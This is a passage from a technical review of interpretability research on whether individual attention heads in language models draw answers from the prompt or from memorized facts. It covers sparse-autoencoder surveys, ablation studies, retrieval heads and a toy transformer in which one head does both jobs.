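- **A head does two jobs on one prompt.** It might raise London's logit by reading "London" and Warsaw's by reading "Poland" at the same time. Neither label would then describe the head fully, even on that prompt.
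- **Several heads share one job.** Each might add a little to London's logit, with none of them decisive. The label would then belong to the group.

Evidence that a head copies on one prompt and retrieves on another does not show that it does both at once. Similarly, several heads can share a function without any of them having a second one.

### Different jobs on different prompts

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest survey of single heads. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each has a single meaning, such as "the next word is 'board' because it followed this word earlier".

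Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small, on the outputs of the layer's 12 heads joined end to end. Each feature direction $d_i$ therefore consists of 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much of the feature that head writes. The share of head $k$ in feature $i$ is

$$\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

For each of the model's 144 heads, the researchers inspected the ten features in which the head had the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

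Kissane and colleagues checked one case without the autoencoder. Head 10.2 (head 2 of layer 10) appeared both to copy digits from earlier in a prompt, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and to predict the characters that follow "pic.twitter.com/" in web addresses. They built a set of prompts for each task and ablated every head in the layer in turn. Ablating head 10.2 hurt performance the most on both sets. The first task uses information from the prompt, while the second relies at least partly on what the model learned about web addresses in training. Head 10.2 therefore resembles a head that uses context on one prompt and memory on another, although the learned pattern is a text format rather than a fact, and the two sources never conflict.

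The 90% figure is less certain than the result for head 10.2 because it depends on human judgments about which features are related. A broad category such as "copying" would make more heads look single-purpose than narrow ones such as "copying digits" and "copying names". The autoencoders also reproduce the layers' outputs imperfectly.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, looked for separate jobs in a head's weights. They applied singular value decomposition, which Yu and colleagues had used on $W_{OV}$, to $W_{QK}$ as well, the matrix that determines where a head reads. The decomposition gives pairs of directions, $q$ and $k$, each with a strength $\lambda$. If $x_i$ is the vector at the position where the head writes and $x_j$ the vector at a possible source, the pair adds

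$$\lambda\,(x_i\cdot q)(x_j\cdot k)$$

to the score that the softmax turns into attention. A pair has a strong effect only if both vectors match it.

In head 25 of layer 11 in Llama 3.2 1B, one pair of directions responds to holidays and seasonal events, and the word "pumpkin" attends to "Halloween". Another pair responds to phrases about places, such as "from" followed by a place name. When Cho and colleagues set the strength of the holiday pair to zero, the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" weakened. They described the directions with an automatic tool, and warn that such tools can produce plausible descriptions even of random directions. The intervention is better evidence than the descriptions that the holiday pair is real, but they measured its effect on attention, not on the model's answers.

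A head's behavior can also change by degrees. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compare what a head writes on a prompt with what its average behavior would predict. They run a model over a large body of web text and record, for frequent tokens, how much attention one token usually pays to another and what vector the head usually moves. If no token occurs twice in the prompt, the difference between the actual and the predicted output is

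$$\sum_t (a_t-\hat a_t)\,v_t+\sum_t \hat a_t\,(v_t-\bar v_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the head's attention to token $t$, and $\hat a_t$ is the attention predicted from the averages. The vector $v_t$ is what the head would write if it read only from that token, and $\bar v_t$ is the average of this vector for the same token over the web text. The first sum is large when the head reads from unusual places, and the second is large when the vectors it reads contain unusual information from the surrounding text.

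Adler and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 128-token passages, each repeated once. During the second copy, the heads moved further from their average behavior, and head 5.1 changed the most. This head is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It is not among the 20 heads that deviate most in ordinary text, but that ranking averages a head's outputs before making the comparison, so the two results are not strictly comparable. The scores of those 20 heads fall gradually from 0.41 to 0.25, with no gap that would separate a class of context heads from the rest.

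A head can score high without being a context head in a knowledge conflict. The three highest-ranked heads mainly carry information about token positions. Retrieving a memorized fact could also produce a high score. The token "Jordan" refers to a country in some texts and a basketball player in others, so a head that retrieves "basketball" from it after "Michael" would deviate from its average for that token, even though the fact comes from training.

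### Two jobs on one prompt

To show that a head does two jobs at once, researchers have to split its output on a single prompt into parts. Chughtai and colleagues did this by calculating how much of a head's contribution to each logit came from each word it read. They studied prompts without false statements, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b.

They split each head's contribution to the correct answer into a part from the subject ("The Colosseum") and a part from the relation ("is in the country of"). If the subject's part was on average more than ten times the relation's, they called the head a subject head. In the reverse case, they called it a relation head. They called the remaining heads mixed.

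Subject heads are quite specialized, and each extracts the same kind of fact even when it is irrelevant. For example, one promotes "basketball" on a prompt about Michael Jordan's country. Relation heads promote many answers of the right type, largely regardless of the subject. On a prompt about a country's capital, they raise the logits of many cities. In a knowledge conflict, such a head could raise the logits of both London and Warsaw, as the invented head C does.

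Mixed heads do both jobs on the same prompt. They extract Italy in particular from "Colosseum" and promote a range of countries, including Italy, from "country of". These contributions add up in the head's output. This is direct evidence that one head can make two separate contributions at once, but both come from what the model learned in training. Chughtai and colleagues did not test whether a head can support a false answer from the prompt and a memorized answer at the same time.

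Dividing the output by source word also has a limit, because earlier heads move information between words. By the time a later head reads "country of", that position already contains information about the Colosseum, so the mixed heads often favor Italy even when they read from the relation. Something similar could happen in the Polish example. "London" comes later in the sentence, so its vector may contain information about Poland. A head could then write information about Warsaw while reading from "London", and the position it read from would not show whether that information came from the prompt or from training.

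### One job shared by several heads

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) divides attention layers into smaller learned units, each of which reads from certain tokens and writes something interpretable. About 25% of these units were spread over several heads. The paper also cites evidence that a single head can do several jobs, since heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" also copy tokens and complete acronyms.

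Heads can also perform different steps of the same task. An induction head depends on earlier heads that record the preceding token at each position. In the ranking by Adler and colleagues, three induction heads are in the top 20, while the previous-token heads they depend on are near the bottom. These earlier heads apply the same rule everywhere, so their average behavior predicts their output well. Copying an answer from a prompt may therefore depend on heads that do not look sensitive to context.

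But heads that seem redundant may have different jobs, as is at least partly true of the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, numbered 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 mostly copies only when at least two tokens match, while head 5.5 often needs only one match. When they changed real examples so that only one token matched, head 5.1's average attention to the token to be copied fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

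A group of heads may be enough to identify where an answer came from. Kahardipraja and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell whether an answer was copied from the passage or recalled from training, based on how strongly 30 to 40 retrieval heads promoted an answer token. It achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the heads were active only occasionally, so the group can indicate the source reliably without every head in it having a fixed role.

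### What attention patterns leave out

Attention weights are the easiest part of a head to inspect, and they suggest that very few heads do only one thing. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in passages from four novels. Oskin sorted this attention into twelve operations, such as reading the previous token, reading 17 to 64 tokens back, or reading an earlier occurrence of the current token. The sorting excludes "sink" tokens, which received 60% of all attention. These are tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, that receive attention when a head has nothing useful to read.

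For the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of the remaining attention. Oskin classified one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. But after merging the twelve operations into four broader families, Oskin counted 191 heads as nearly pure readers of nearby text.

These percentages combine 102,400 positions. A head could reach 23% by performing one operation at a time and switching often, or by dividing its attention at every position. The measurement is therefore evidence that most heads have more than one attention pattern, but it does not show whether they perform different operations on different prompts or several at once.

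These operations also don't correspond to context and memory. In the Polish prompt, "London" is about 12 tokens before the final colon and the first "Poland" about 14. Under Oskin's categories, reading either word would be the same operation, reading 9 to 16 tokens back, although "London" could supply the context answer and "Poland" the memorized one. Even a head that attends only to "London" might be copying it or suppressing it. The attention weights don't show which, because that depends on $W_{OV}$ and the vector at that position.

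Attention is also a poor measure of importance. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review experiments in which very different attention weights led to the same prediction, and others in which removing heads with high attention weights had little effect. Conversely, a small share of attention can matter. In Oskin's measurements, reading an earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token just before it, took only 2.5% of attention. Yet a rule that copied the word after the occurrence chosen by 16 such heads improved predictions of the model's next token more than any rule Oskin built without attention.

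In Llama, Kahardipraja and colleagues found that removing 20 context heads chosen by relevance reduced recall about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by their attention patterns.

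## Comparisons across prompts and model families

The label "memory head" should fit a head across different prompts if it names a property of that head. If it names a general kind of component, the same search should also find memory heads in other models. Some heads reverse their effect when the type of conflict or the subject changes, so they fail the first test. Groups of heads are more stable, especially between a model and its fine-tuned versions.

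### One model, three kinds of prompt

Li and colleagues used one model (Gemma) and one task (naming capitals), with prompts that contained no false statement, a substitution conflict or a coherent conflict. They set the output of one component at a time to zero and measured how the probability of an answer changed. This change is the total effect with its sign reversed, so a positive number means the component had been lowering the answer's probability.

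They first tested large components, zeroing the MLP, the attention module (all the layer's heads together), or both in each of the model's 26 layers. Nearly every removal made the memorized answer less likely when the prompt contained no false statement, and more likely when it contained a coherent conflict. With substitution conflicts, some removals made the memorized answer more likely and others made it less likely. Only six attention modules and one MLP made the memorized answer more likely in all three conditions when removed, and no whole layer did.

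These counts are weaker evidence against fixed roles than they seem. When the prompt contains no false statement, there is no context answer to copy. Removing a component that only copies would therefore raise the probability of the memorized answer in the two conflict conditions but not in the third, so the counts would leave out a component whose role is consistent. The effect of a removal also depends on how likely the memorized answer was beforehand. Gemma names the right capital 94% of the time when nothing contradicts it, so almost any damage will make that answer less likely. Under a coherent conflict, the memorized answer starts with a probability of about 0.03 and can hardly fall further.

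The results for single heads are more telling. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much their removal raised the context answer under substitution, and then removed the same heads under a coherent conflict. The table gives the change in probability for the top four:

| Head removed | Context answer, substitution | Context answer, coherent | Memorized answer, substitution | Memorized answer, coherent |
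|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Li and colleagues call these "context heads", but removing them under substitution makes the context answer more likely, so in that condition they behave like memory heads by the definitions used so far. Two of the four reverse their effect depending on the prompt. Head 9.3, for example, makes the context answer less likely when the false statement is a single sentence and more likely when the falsehood fills a passage.

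General damage could explain part of the reversal, since a context answer that starts out very likely has more room to fall than to rise. But damage alone would probably spread the lost probability over many words, whereas slightly more than half of what the context answer lost went to the correct capital. Selection is also a poor explanation, because heads chosen for large effects in one condition will tend to show smaller effects in another, not effects of similar size in the opposite direction.

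Even the two heads that keep their direction are doubtful memory heads. Removing head 8.0 under substitution raised the context answer by 0.18 but lowered the memorized answer by only 0.03. The other 0.15 came from words that matched neither answer, so the head had mostly been promoting those words.

These are total effects, so they don't show whether head 9.3 writes something different in the two conditions or whether later components respond differently to the same output. Li and colleagues favor an explanation based on what a head receives from earlier layers and support it with a theoretical model of a small transformer.

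It is also unclear which feature of the coherent passage causes the reversal. The passage is more persuasive than a single sentence, but it is also longer, and length alone can change a model's answers. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between a false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8b, the share of context answers rose from 29% to 93%. When they put the same text before the false statement, the share was only 41%. In other families, the inserted text often had the opposite effect, lowering the share by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the base version of Ministral-3 3B. To find out what reverses a head, researchers would need to test it with unrelated text as long as the coherent passage.

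### Heads that change sides with the subject

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile three earlier studies of competing facts. All three found heads that make the model more likely to give the memorized answer, but they explained the effect differently. Ortu and colleagues proposed that such heads suppress the false answer. A study of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small concluded that the head suppresses copying whether or not the copied word is false. Yu and colleagues found a head associated with geographic words.

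To decide between the first two accounts, Campregher and colleagues reused the prompts and intervention from Ortu and colleagues. The intervention multiplies a head's attention from the last position to the false answer by a factor $\alpha$. The heads in question read the false answer and lower its logit, so increasing their attention to it lowers the logit further. In GPT-2 small, setting $\alpha=10$ for two heads (10.7 and 11.10) raised the number of memorized answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers had little effect.

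They then replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one. Strengthening the heads now made the share of correct answers fall below 70% at $\alpha=10$ in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, which should not happen if the heads suppressed only false statements. The heads therefore appear to suppress copying in general. This favors the memorized answer when the prompt is false but works against the correct answer when the prompt is true, so "memory head" describes their effect only on prompts that contain a false statement.

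Another weakness of the prompts was that in 62% of those for GPT-2 small, the correct answer was part of the subject's name. At $\alpha=10$, the model gave the correct answer for 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. For those other prompts, 45% of its answers matched neither the false statement nor the fact. Much of the apparent recall from training may therefore have been copying from the subject's name.

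Wording had less effect on which answer the heads favored. The original prompts began with "Redefine", and the important heads in GPT-2 small favored the same answer when it was replaced with "Update", "Pretend the following is true" or one of several other openings. Strengthening the two heads also raised the number of memorized answers under every combination of three sentence patterns, although the best value of $\alpha$ varied.

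The type of answer mattered more. Campregher and colleagues sorted the prompts by whether the answer was, for example, a place, a language or an organization, and calculated each head's direct effect on the gap between the context answer and the memorized answer. In GPT-2 small, the effects of the most influential heads varied in size across answer types but not in direction. In Pythia-6.9B, the direction reversed for two heads. One of them, head 24.5, favored the context answer for locations and the memorized answer for languages, and had little effect on the gap for organizations.

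Averaged over the whole dataset, head 24.5 contributed only 0.03 to the gap, but its contribution had a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts. Head 18.10, the other head that switched, contributed 0.00 on average. A search based on averages would have missed both heads.

This result complements that of Li and colleagues. It concerns direct effects, so the responses of later components cannot explain the reversal. However, Campregher and colleagues did not test whether altering these two heads changed the model's answers. Neither study measured both kinds of effect for a head that reversed.

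Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, also repeated the experiments of Ortu and colleagues and found that the effect of heads 10.7 and 11.10 depends heavily on the prompt's topic. They sorted the GPT-2 prompts into categories with a classifier. When they strengthened the two heads, memorized answers became the majority in only three categories: cars, computers, and internet and telecommunications. Cars and computers accounted for more than half of all the prompts. Nearly all the prompts in those two categories were about which company makes a product, and the product's name usually began with the company's, as in "Microsoft Office 2007".

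Other interventions have similar limits. The memory head that Yu and colleagues found for capitals did not have the expected effect on facts from other fields. Li and colleagues report that the heads PH3 selected using facts about capitals worked for official languages but not for company headquarters.

Changing the prompt can have as large an effect as changing the heads. Dotsinski and colleagues rewrote the second sentence of each prompt as a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" Without any intervention on the heads, this raised the share of memorized answers in GPT-2 small from 5% to 50%. Strengthening the two heads in the original format raised it to 46%.

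### What a model's answers can show about its heads

Fouilhé and colleagues studied these effects in the widest range of models, 31 from four families. Larger models generally gave the memorized answer more often. Across all models and six kinds of fact, the rank correlation between size and the share of memorized answers was 0.53, where 1 would mean that a larger model always gave more of them. This is partly because larger models know more. When the prompt contained no false statement, the smallest Pythia model they tested recalled 13% of the facts and the largest recalled 53%. The trend also varied between families, and for company headquarters, larger Pythia models tended to give the memorized answer less often.

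Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, shifted the balance in different directions. The table shows the average change in the share of memorized answers, in percentage points, compared with the base models:

| Post-trained models | World capitals | All six kinds of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −10.0 | −12.7 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | +41.4 | +20.9 |
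| Ministral-3 Reasoning | −13.8 | −5.0 |

These averages conceal larger changes. For book authors, post-training lowered the share by 60 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 62 points in the 8B Instruct version of Ministral-3. (All models received plain text without the usual chat format and could write only ten tokens, which puts the reasoning models at a disadvantage.)

The wording of the question had the largest effect, reaching 95 points for Qwen3-14B, as described earlier (Fouilhé and colleagues give a maximum of 80 in their abstract). Qwen3-32B was almost as sensitive, with its share of memorized answers rising from 2% to 95% when the wording changed. The GPT-2 models varied by only 7 to 16 points.

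None of this shows that individual heads change roles, because the model's answer can change even when each head keeps supporting the same one. Suppose a context head adds 3 points to London's logit under one wording and 1 point under another, while a memory head adds 2 points to Warsaw's under both. London wins by a point under the first wording, and Warsaw wins by a point under the second. A model may also give the same answer under two wordings while different heads produce it.

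Fouilhé and colleagues examined the models' internals only at the level of whole layers. They multiplied the residual stream after each layer by the unembedding matrix to see which answer it favored. In every family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. A few late heads could be determining the outcome, but this measurement cannot attribute it to any of them because the residual stream sums the outputs of all heads and MLPs. The study does show that a head search with a single prompt wording samples a small and possibly unusual part of the model's behavior.

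A model's answer can also depend on whether the prompt names its subject or shows a picture of it. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026, *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*) gave models that accept both images and text a written false statement about a building, an artwork or a celebrity, then identified the subject by name or by picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the memorized answer 2% of the time with the name and 83% with the picture. The difference was smaller for most other questions, and Gemma-3-27B showed hardly any.

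To explain this, Paraselli and colleagues prevented the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement. When the subject appeared by name, the models shifted strongly towards the memorized answer. Most of that shift disappeared when the researchers also kept the MLP outputs at those positions at their original values. Attention to the false statement seems to stop the MLPs from looking up the stored fact. When the subject appeared as a picture, blocking attention made little difference, probably because the models recognize the subject too late for this to work.

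These interventions covered whole attention modules, so they do not identify particular heads. But they suggest that a head could help the model output the context answer without copying it, by preventing recall at an earlier position. A ranking by total effect would count such a head as a context head when the prompt names the subject, but the head might have no such effect when the prompt shows a picture.

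### Why head numbers do not carry over between models

To compare heads in different models, researchers need a way to tell which ones correspond. Their numbers are no help. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of addition makes no difference:

$$\sum_{h}\text{head}_{h}=\sum_{h}\text{head}_{\pi(h)}$$

for any reordering $\pi$. Exchanging all the weights of head 3 and head 7 in a layer therefore gives a model that computes exactly the same function. Which head ends up with which job depends on the random weights with which training began. Even two copies of one architecture, trained separately on the same text, need not have matching heads at the same numbers.

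Layer numbers are a little more informative than head numbers, because layers operate in a fixed order. But layer 15, which contains the memory head in Pythia-1.4b, is two thirds of the way through that model and only one third of the way through GPT-2 XL. Both numbers do correspond between a base model and its fine-tuned versions, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's trained weights and keeps its numbering. Head 15.7 is therefore the same component before and after fine-tuning.

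For separately trained models, researchers have to match heads by what they do. They give both models the same prompts, limited to facts that both can recall, and measure which tokens each head attends to, how it changes the logit of each answer, and how the output changes when it is removed. Two heads correspond if these measurements agree across substitution conflicts, coherent conflicts and different subjects, including any reversals. There may be no one-to-one match, since one model can use several heads for what another does with one.

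Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the same search for heads in three models. They confirmed that a small number of heads have most of the influence over whether GPT-2 small gives the context answer or the memorized one. The same was true of Pythia-6.9B, though more heads were involved. In Llama 3.1 8B, only head 27.20 stood out, and it favored the context answer, while several heads each weakly supported the memorized answer. Switching off head 27.20, or strengthening the two heads that most favored the memorized answer, raised the share of memorized answers from 15% to at most 22%.

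The roles may be less concentrated in Llama, or the method may work less well there. About half of the final logit for each answer appeared only in the last layer, and Dotsinski and colleagues could not explain why. Kahardipraja and colleagues used a different score on an instruction-tuned version of the same model and found heads whose removal had large effects, but they removed at least 20 at a time. The two results are compatible if Llama has heads with recognizable roles but no single head that matters much.

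### Retrieval heads as a test case

Much of the evidence on stability concerns retrieval heads, which copy words from a long prompt into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified them by hiding a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asking about it. A head gets credit for a token if it attends most strongly to that token in the needle just as the model outputs it. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of those for which head $h$ gets credit, the head's retrieval score is

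$$\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}.$$

Wu and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, and in each model about 3% to 6% of heads had an average retrieval score above 0.1. Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads severely reduced the models' ability to find the needle, while removing random heads had a much weaker effect. Removing retrieval heads made little difference when Mistral-7B-Instruct answered questions without writing out its reasoning, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it was drawing on stored knowledge. These results support the idea that some heads retrieve information from the context and not from memory. However, the needles were chosen so that the models could not know them from training, so the needle tests did not show how these heads behave when a model has also memorized an answer.

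The correlation between scores in base models and versions derived from them was above 0.8, whether the further training had extended the length of text a model could handle or turned it into a chat assistant. Between families it was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to differences in pretraining. But heads are numbered arbitrarily, so the correlation would be low even if two families had heads with identical functions. A list of heads from one family is therefore useless in another, but the low correlation doesn't show that the families retrieve information differently.

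Attention heads have similar retrieval scores in base models and the models derived from them, yet post-training can change a model's preference for context or memory by tens of percentage points. If both hold in the same model, the change in preference may come from how strongly each head contributes, or from other components. This is a conjecture, because the two findings come from different models.

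The heads in use change from one token to the next within a single answer. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, repeated the needle test with random strings of characters and recorded which heads were copying at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were active at a time on average, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once. They also compared sets of heads using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. In five models, the similarity between the active heads and a fixed list of the 20 heads with the highest average scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. Between one token and the next, the sets of active heads had a similarity of 0.28 to 0.51.

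In Llama 3.1 8B, the active heads change from token to token but come largely from a stable pool. Lin and colleagues conclude instead that a fixed list misses most of what happens. They argue that the active heads do not simply rotate within a larger fixed pool, because the similarity fell to 0.12 when they lengthened the list to 100 heads. But a set of 13 heads cannot have a similarity above 0.13 with a list of 100, even if all 13 are on the list, so a value of 0.12 means that about 12 of the 13 active heads were on it. By the same calculation, 8 or 9 of them were among the top 20.

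Disabling the active heads at each token damaged retrieval far more than disabling the same number of heads from the fixed list. This is partly because Lin and colleagues let the model produce each token once, picked the heads that were attending to that token in the needle, and then reran the step without them. The experiment shows that these heads matter when they are active, but not that their role is unpredictable.

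Retrieval heads are also partly stable across languages. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares them in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. The share of retrieval heads common to all five languages was 58% in Qwen2.5-7B, 46% in Llama 3.1 8B and 42% in Phi3.5-3B. In Phi, another 20% were active only in English.

A search can find retrieval heads in different model families, but how sharply they stand out from other heads depends on the family. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained models to prefer their normal responses over those they gave with their retrieval heads disabled. On a long-text benchmark, this raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 46.4 to 48.7 at the longest setting. Qwen3-8B improved only from 44.7 to 45.6, and disabling random heads instead worked slightly better. Ma and Okazaki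 attribute the difference to how retrieval scores are distributed across heads. Models that concentrate retrieval in a small set of heads gained more from the training.

### What different searches have in common

Some apparent instability may come from searching too narrowly. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) studied prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is true, but it makes the model more likely to answer "Tokyo". *Llama See, Llama Do* had found that the heads responsible for this distraction largely differ from one relation to another.

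Zheng and Shi searched Llama 3.1 8B for heads whose removal reduces the distraction. They ran one search for each of 19 relations, including capitals, object colors and the parts of things, and one for a mixture of all relations. Each search selected 80 heads. The mixed set shared an average of 33 heads with each single-relation set, compared with about 6 expected by chance, and 75 of its 80 heads appeared in at least one single-relation set.

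Recovery measures the effect of removing a set of heads. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the distracting one, and recovery is the increase in this margin after removal, divided by the amount the distracting sentence had reduced it. A recovery of 1 means that the removal exactly cancels the distraction. The mixed set averaged 1.46, and the sets for single relations averaged 1.40. A set of heads that the single-relation searches rarely selected reached only 0.08. Zheng and Shi repeated the main experiments in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

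This is good evidence that searches on different subjects find a common core of heads. The subject still matters, because a set worked much better on the relation it was selected for than on related ones, and slightly better on related ones than on unrelated ones. A recovery above 1 means that after the removal, the model favored Beijing over Tokyo more strongly than it did with no distracting sentence. The prompts never state anything false about China, so the results may not extend to heads that reverse between substitution and coherent conflicts.

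In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose output, translated into words, describes the task. For a question about capitals, such a head might promote "cities". In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an average of 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task in words or gave examples of it. In three model families, the heads in base models largely overlapped with those in the instruction-tuned versions.

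The criterion was lenient, since a head qualified if a suitable word was among its ten highest-scoring tokens on at least 10% of the prompts. But Yang and colleagues also tested what the heads do by taking their average output from prompts in one style and inserting it into prompts such as "Japan:", which give no hint of the task. Outputs from both styles improved the model's answers to a similar degree, while outputs from a related task did not.

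One of these heads, 16.25, promotes "cities" on prompts about capitals and "companies" on prompts about who makes a product. The outputs are completely different, but the label "names the type of answer required" fits both. That label wouldn't indicate whether the head favors London or Warsaw, since both are cities.

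## A small transformer in which one head does both jobs

Two of the four Gemma heads that Li and colleagues tested reversed their effect when the false statement grew from a sentence to a passage. They also worked out mathematically how a head with fixed weights could draw on either the prompt or its stored facts, using a transformer small enough to analyze by hand. One head in this transformer both copies from the prompt and recalls facts, which they call a superposition of contextual information and parametric memory.

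*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes representational superposition, in which several features overlap in the same activations, from computational superposition, in which one component's weights perform several operations. The head that Li and colleagues describe is a case of computational superposition.

### Two tasks that end in the same token

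The model has two attention layers with one head each, and no MLP layers. It has to solve two tasks, and every prompt for either task ends with the same special token, $q$.

In the factual recall task, one token stands for both a subject and a relation, such as "Poland, capital". Random filler tokens surround it, and the correct continuation is the memorized answer, "Warsaw". In the induction task, $q$ also occurs earlier in the prompt, and the correct continuation is the token that followed it there. This prompt contains no subject.

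The word "is" corresponds to $q$ in "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is". Induction gives "London", because that word followed "is" earlier, while factual recall gives "Warsaw". Training never includes such a conflict, because each training prompt belongs to only one task. Li and colleagues deliberately used $q$ in both tasks, so you can't tell from the last token which one applies.

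### One head with two sets of associations

The first head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a transformed copy of that token's vector. After this step, the position of "London" holds the vector for "London" and a record that the previous token was $q$.

The second head does the rest. Let $\phi(z)$ be the vector for token $z$, $\phi'(z)$ the transformed copy that the first head writes, $\mu(z)$ the unembedding column for $z$, and $G(s)$ the memorized answer for subject $s$. With vectors as columns, the second head's two matrices are

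$$W_{KQ}=C_1\,\phi'(q)\,\phi(q)^{\top}+C_2\sum_{s}\phi(s)\,\phi(q)^{\top},$$

$$W_{OV}=C_3\sum_{k}\mu(k)\,\phi(k)^{\top}+C_4\sum_{s}\mu(G(s))\,\phi(s)^{\top},$$

where $k$ runs over the filler tokens and $s$ over the subjects. Each product of two vectors works like an entry in a lookup table. Multiplying $\mu(\text{Warsaw})\,\phi(\text{Poland})^{\top}$ by the vector for "Poland" returns the direction that raises Warsaw's logit, and multiplying it by an unrelated vector returns almost nothing.

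The four constants set the strength of each entry:

- $C_1$ scales the attention score of a token that followed an earlier $q$.
- $C_2$ scales the attention score of a subject.
- $C_3$ scales how strongly the head copies a filler token that it reads.
- $C_4$ scales how strongly it promotes the memorized answer for a subject that it reads.

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_3$ alone would make a context head, and the terms with $C_2$ and $C_4$ alone would make a memory head. Li and colleagues prove that, with suitable constants, the combined head solves both tasks perfectly. A factual prompt contains no earlier $q$ for the $C_1$ term to match, and an induction prompt contains no subject for the $C_2$ term to match.

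### The conflict rule

A conflict prompt contains both. If it has $T$ tokens, the second head gives "London" a score of $C_1$, "Poland" a score of $C_2$, and each of the other $T-2$ positions a score near zero. The softmax converts these scores into attention weights:

$$a_{\text{London}}=\frac{e^{C_1}}{Z},\qquad a_{\text{Poland}}=\frac{e^{C_2}}{Z},\qquad Z=e^{C_1}+e^{C_2}+T-2.$$

Multiplying each weight by the matching strength in $W_{OV}$ gives the logits, $C_3e^{C_1}/Z$ for London and $C_4e^{C_2}/Z$ for Warsaw. Since $Z$ is the same in both, the model gives the memorized answer if

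$$e^{C_1}C_3<e^{C_2}C_4,$$

and otherwise the context answer.

Take some invented values: $C_1=2$, $C_3=1$, $C_2=1.5$ and $C_4=2$. The left side is 7.4 and the right side is 9.0, so the memorized answer wins. Raising $C_1$ to 2.5 brings the left side to 12.2, and the context answer wins. The same head produces both outcomes. For a prompt of ten tokens, its contributions are as follows:

| Invented case | Attention to "London" | Attention to "Poland" | Added to London | Added to Warsaw |
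|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1=2$ | 37% | 23% | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| $C_1=2.5$ | 49% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| $C_1=2$, false statement made twice | 56% | 17% | 0.56 | 0.34 |

In every row, the head promotes both answers, so it fails the requirement that a context head or memory head promote the answer from only one source. In the first row, it attends more to "London" than to "Poland" but still promotes Warsaw more strongly, because $C_4$ is twice $C_3$.

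Raising $C_1$ changes the head's weights, so the first two rows describe two different models. The third row keeps the first row's weights and changes only the prompt. A second copy of "London" doubles the left side of the rule to 14.8, so the head now favors the context answer. The two Gemma heads that reversed changed in the same direction, but Li and colleagues did not test whether repetition was the cause.

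If the four constants were the same for every fact, all conflict prompts with a single false statement would have the same winner. Li and colleagues note that in practice the constants should vary between examples, and that they depend on the learning rate and the number of training examples. A fact that is common in the training data could then have a larger $C_2$ or $C_4$, which would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that models give the memorized answer more often for such facts.

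### Removing the first head changes the second

The second head can copy "London" only because the first head has recorded that $q$ came before it. Without the first head, the score for "London" drops from $C_1$ to zero, the same as any other filler token, so $e^{C_1}$ becomes 1 in the formulas. The score for "Poland" stays the same. In the invented case with $C_1=2.5$, London's logit falls from 0.49 to 0.07 and Warsaw's rises from 0.36 to 0.66, so the second head switches from favoring the context answer to favoring the memorized answer.

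Li and colleagues consider a model in which the context answer, "London", strongly dominates. A search that removes one head at a time would label both heads as context heads. Removing the first head makes the second recall the fact, while removing the second spreads the model's probability across all tokens. Even that gives "Warsaw" a better chance than it had when "London" dominated.

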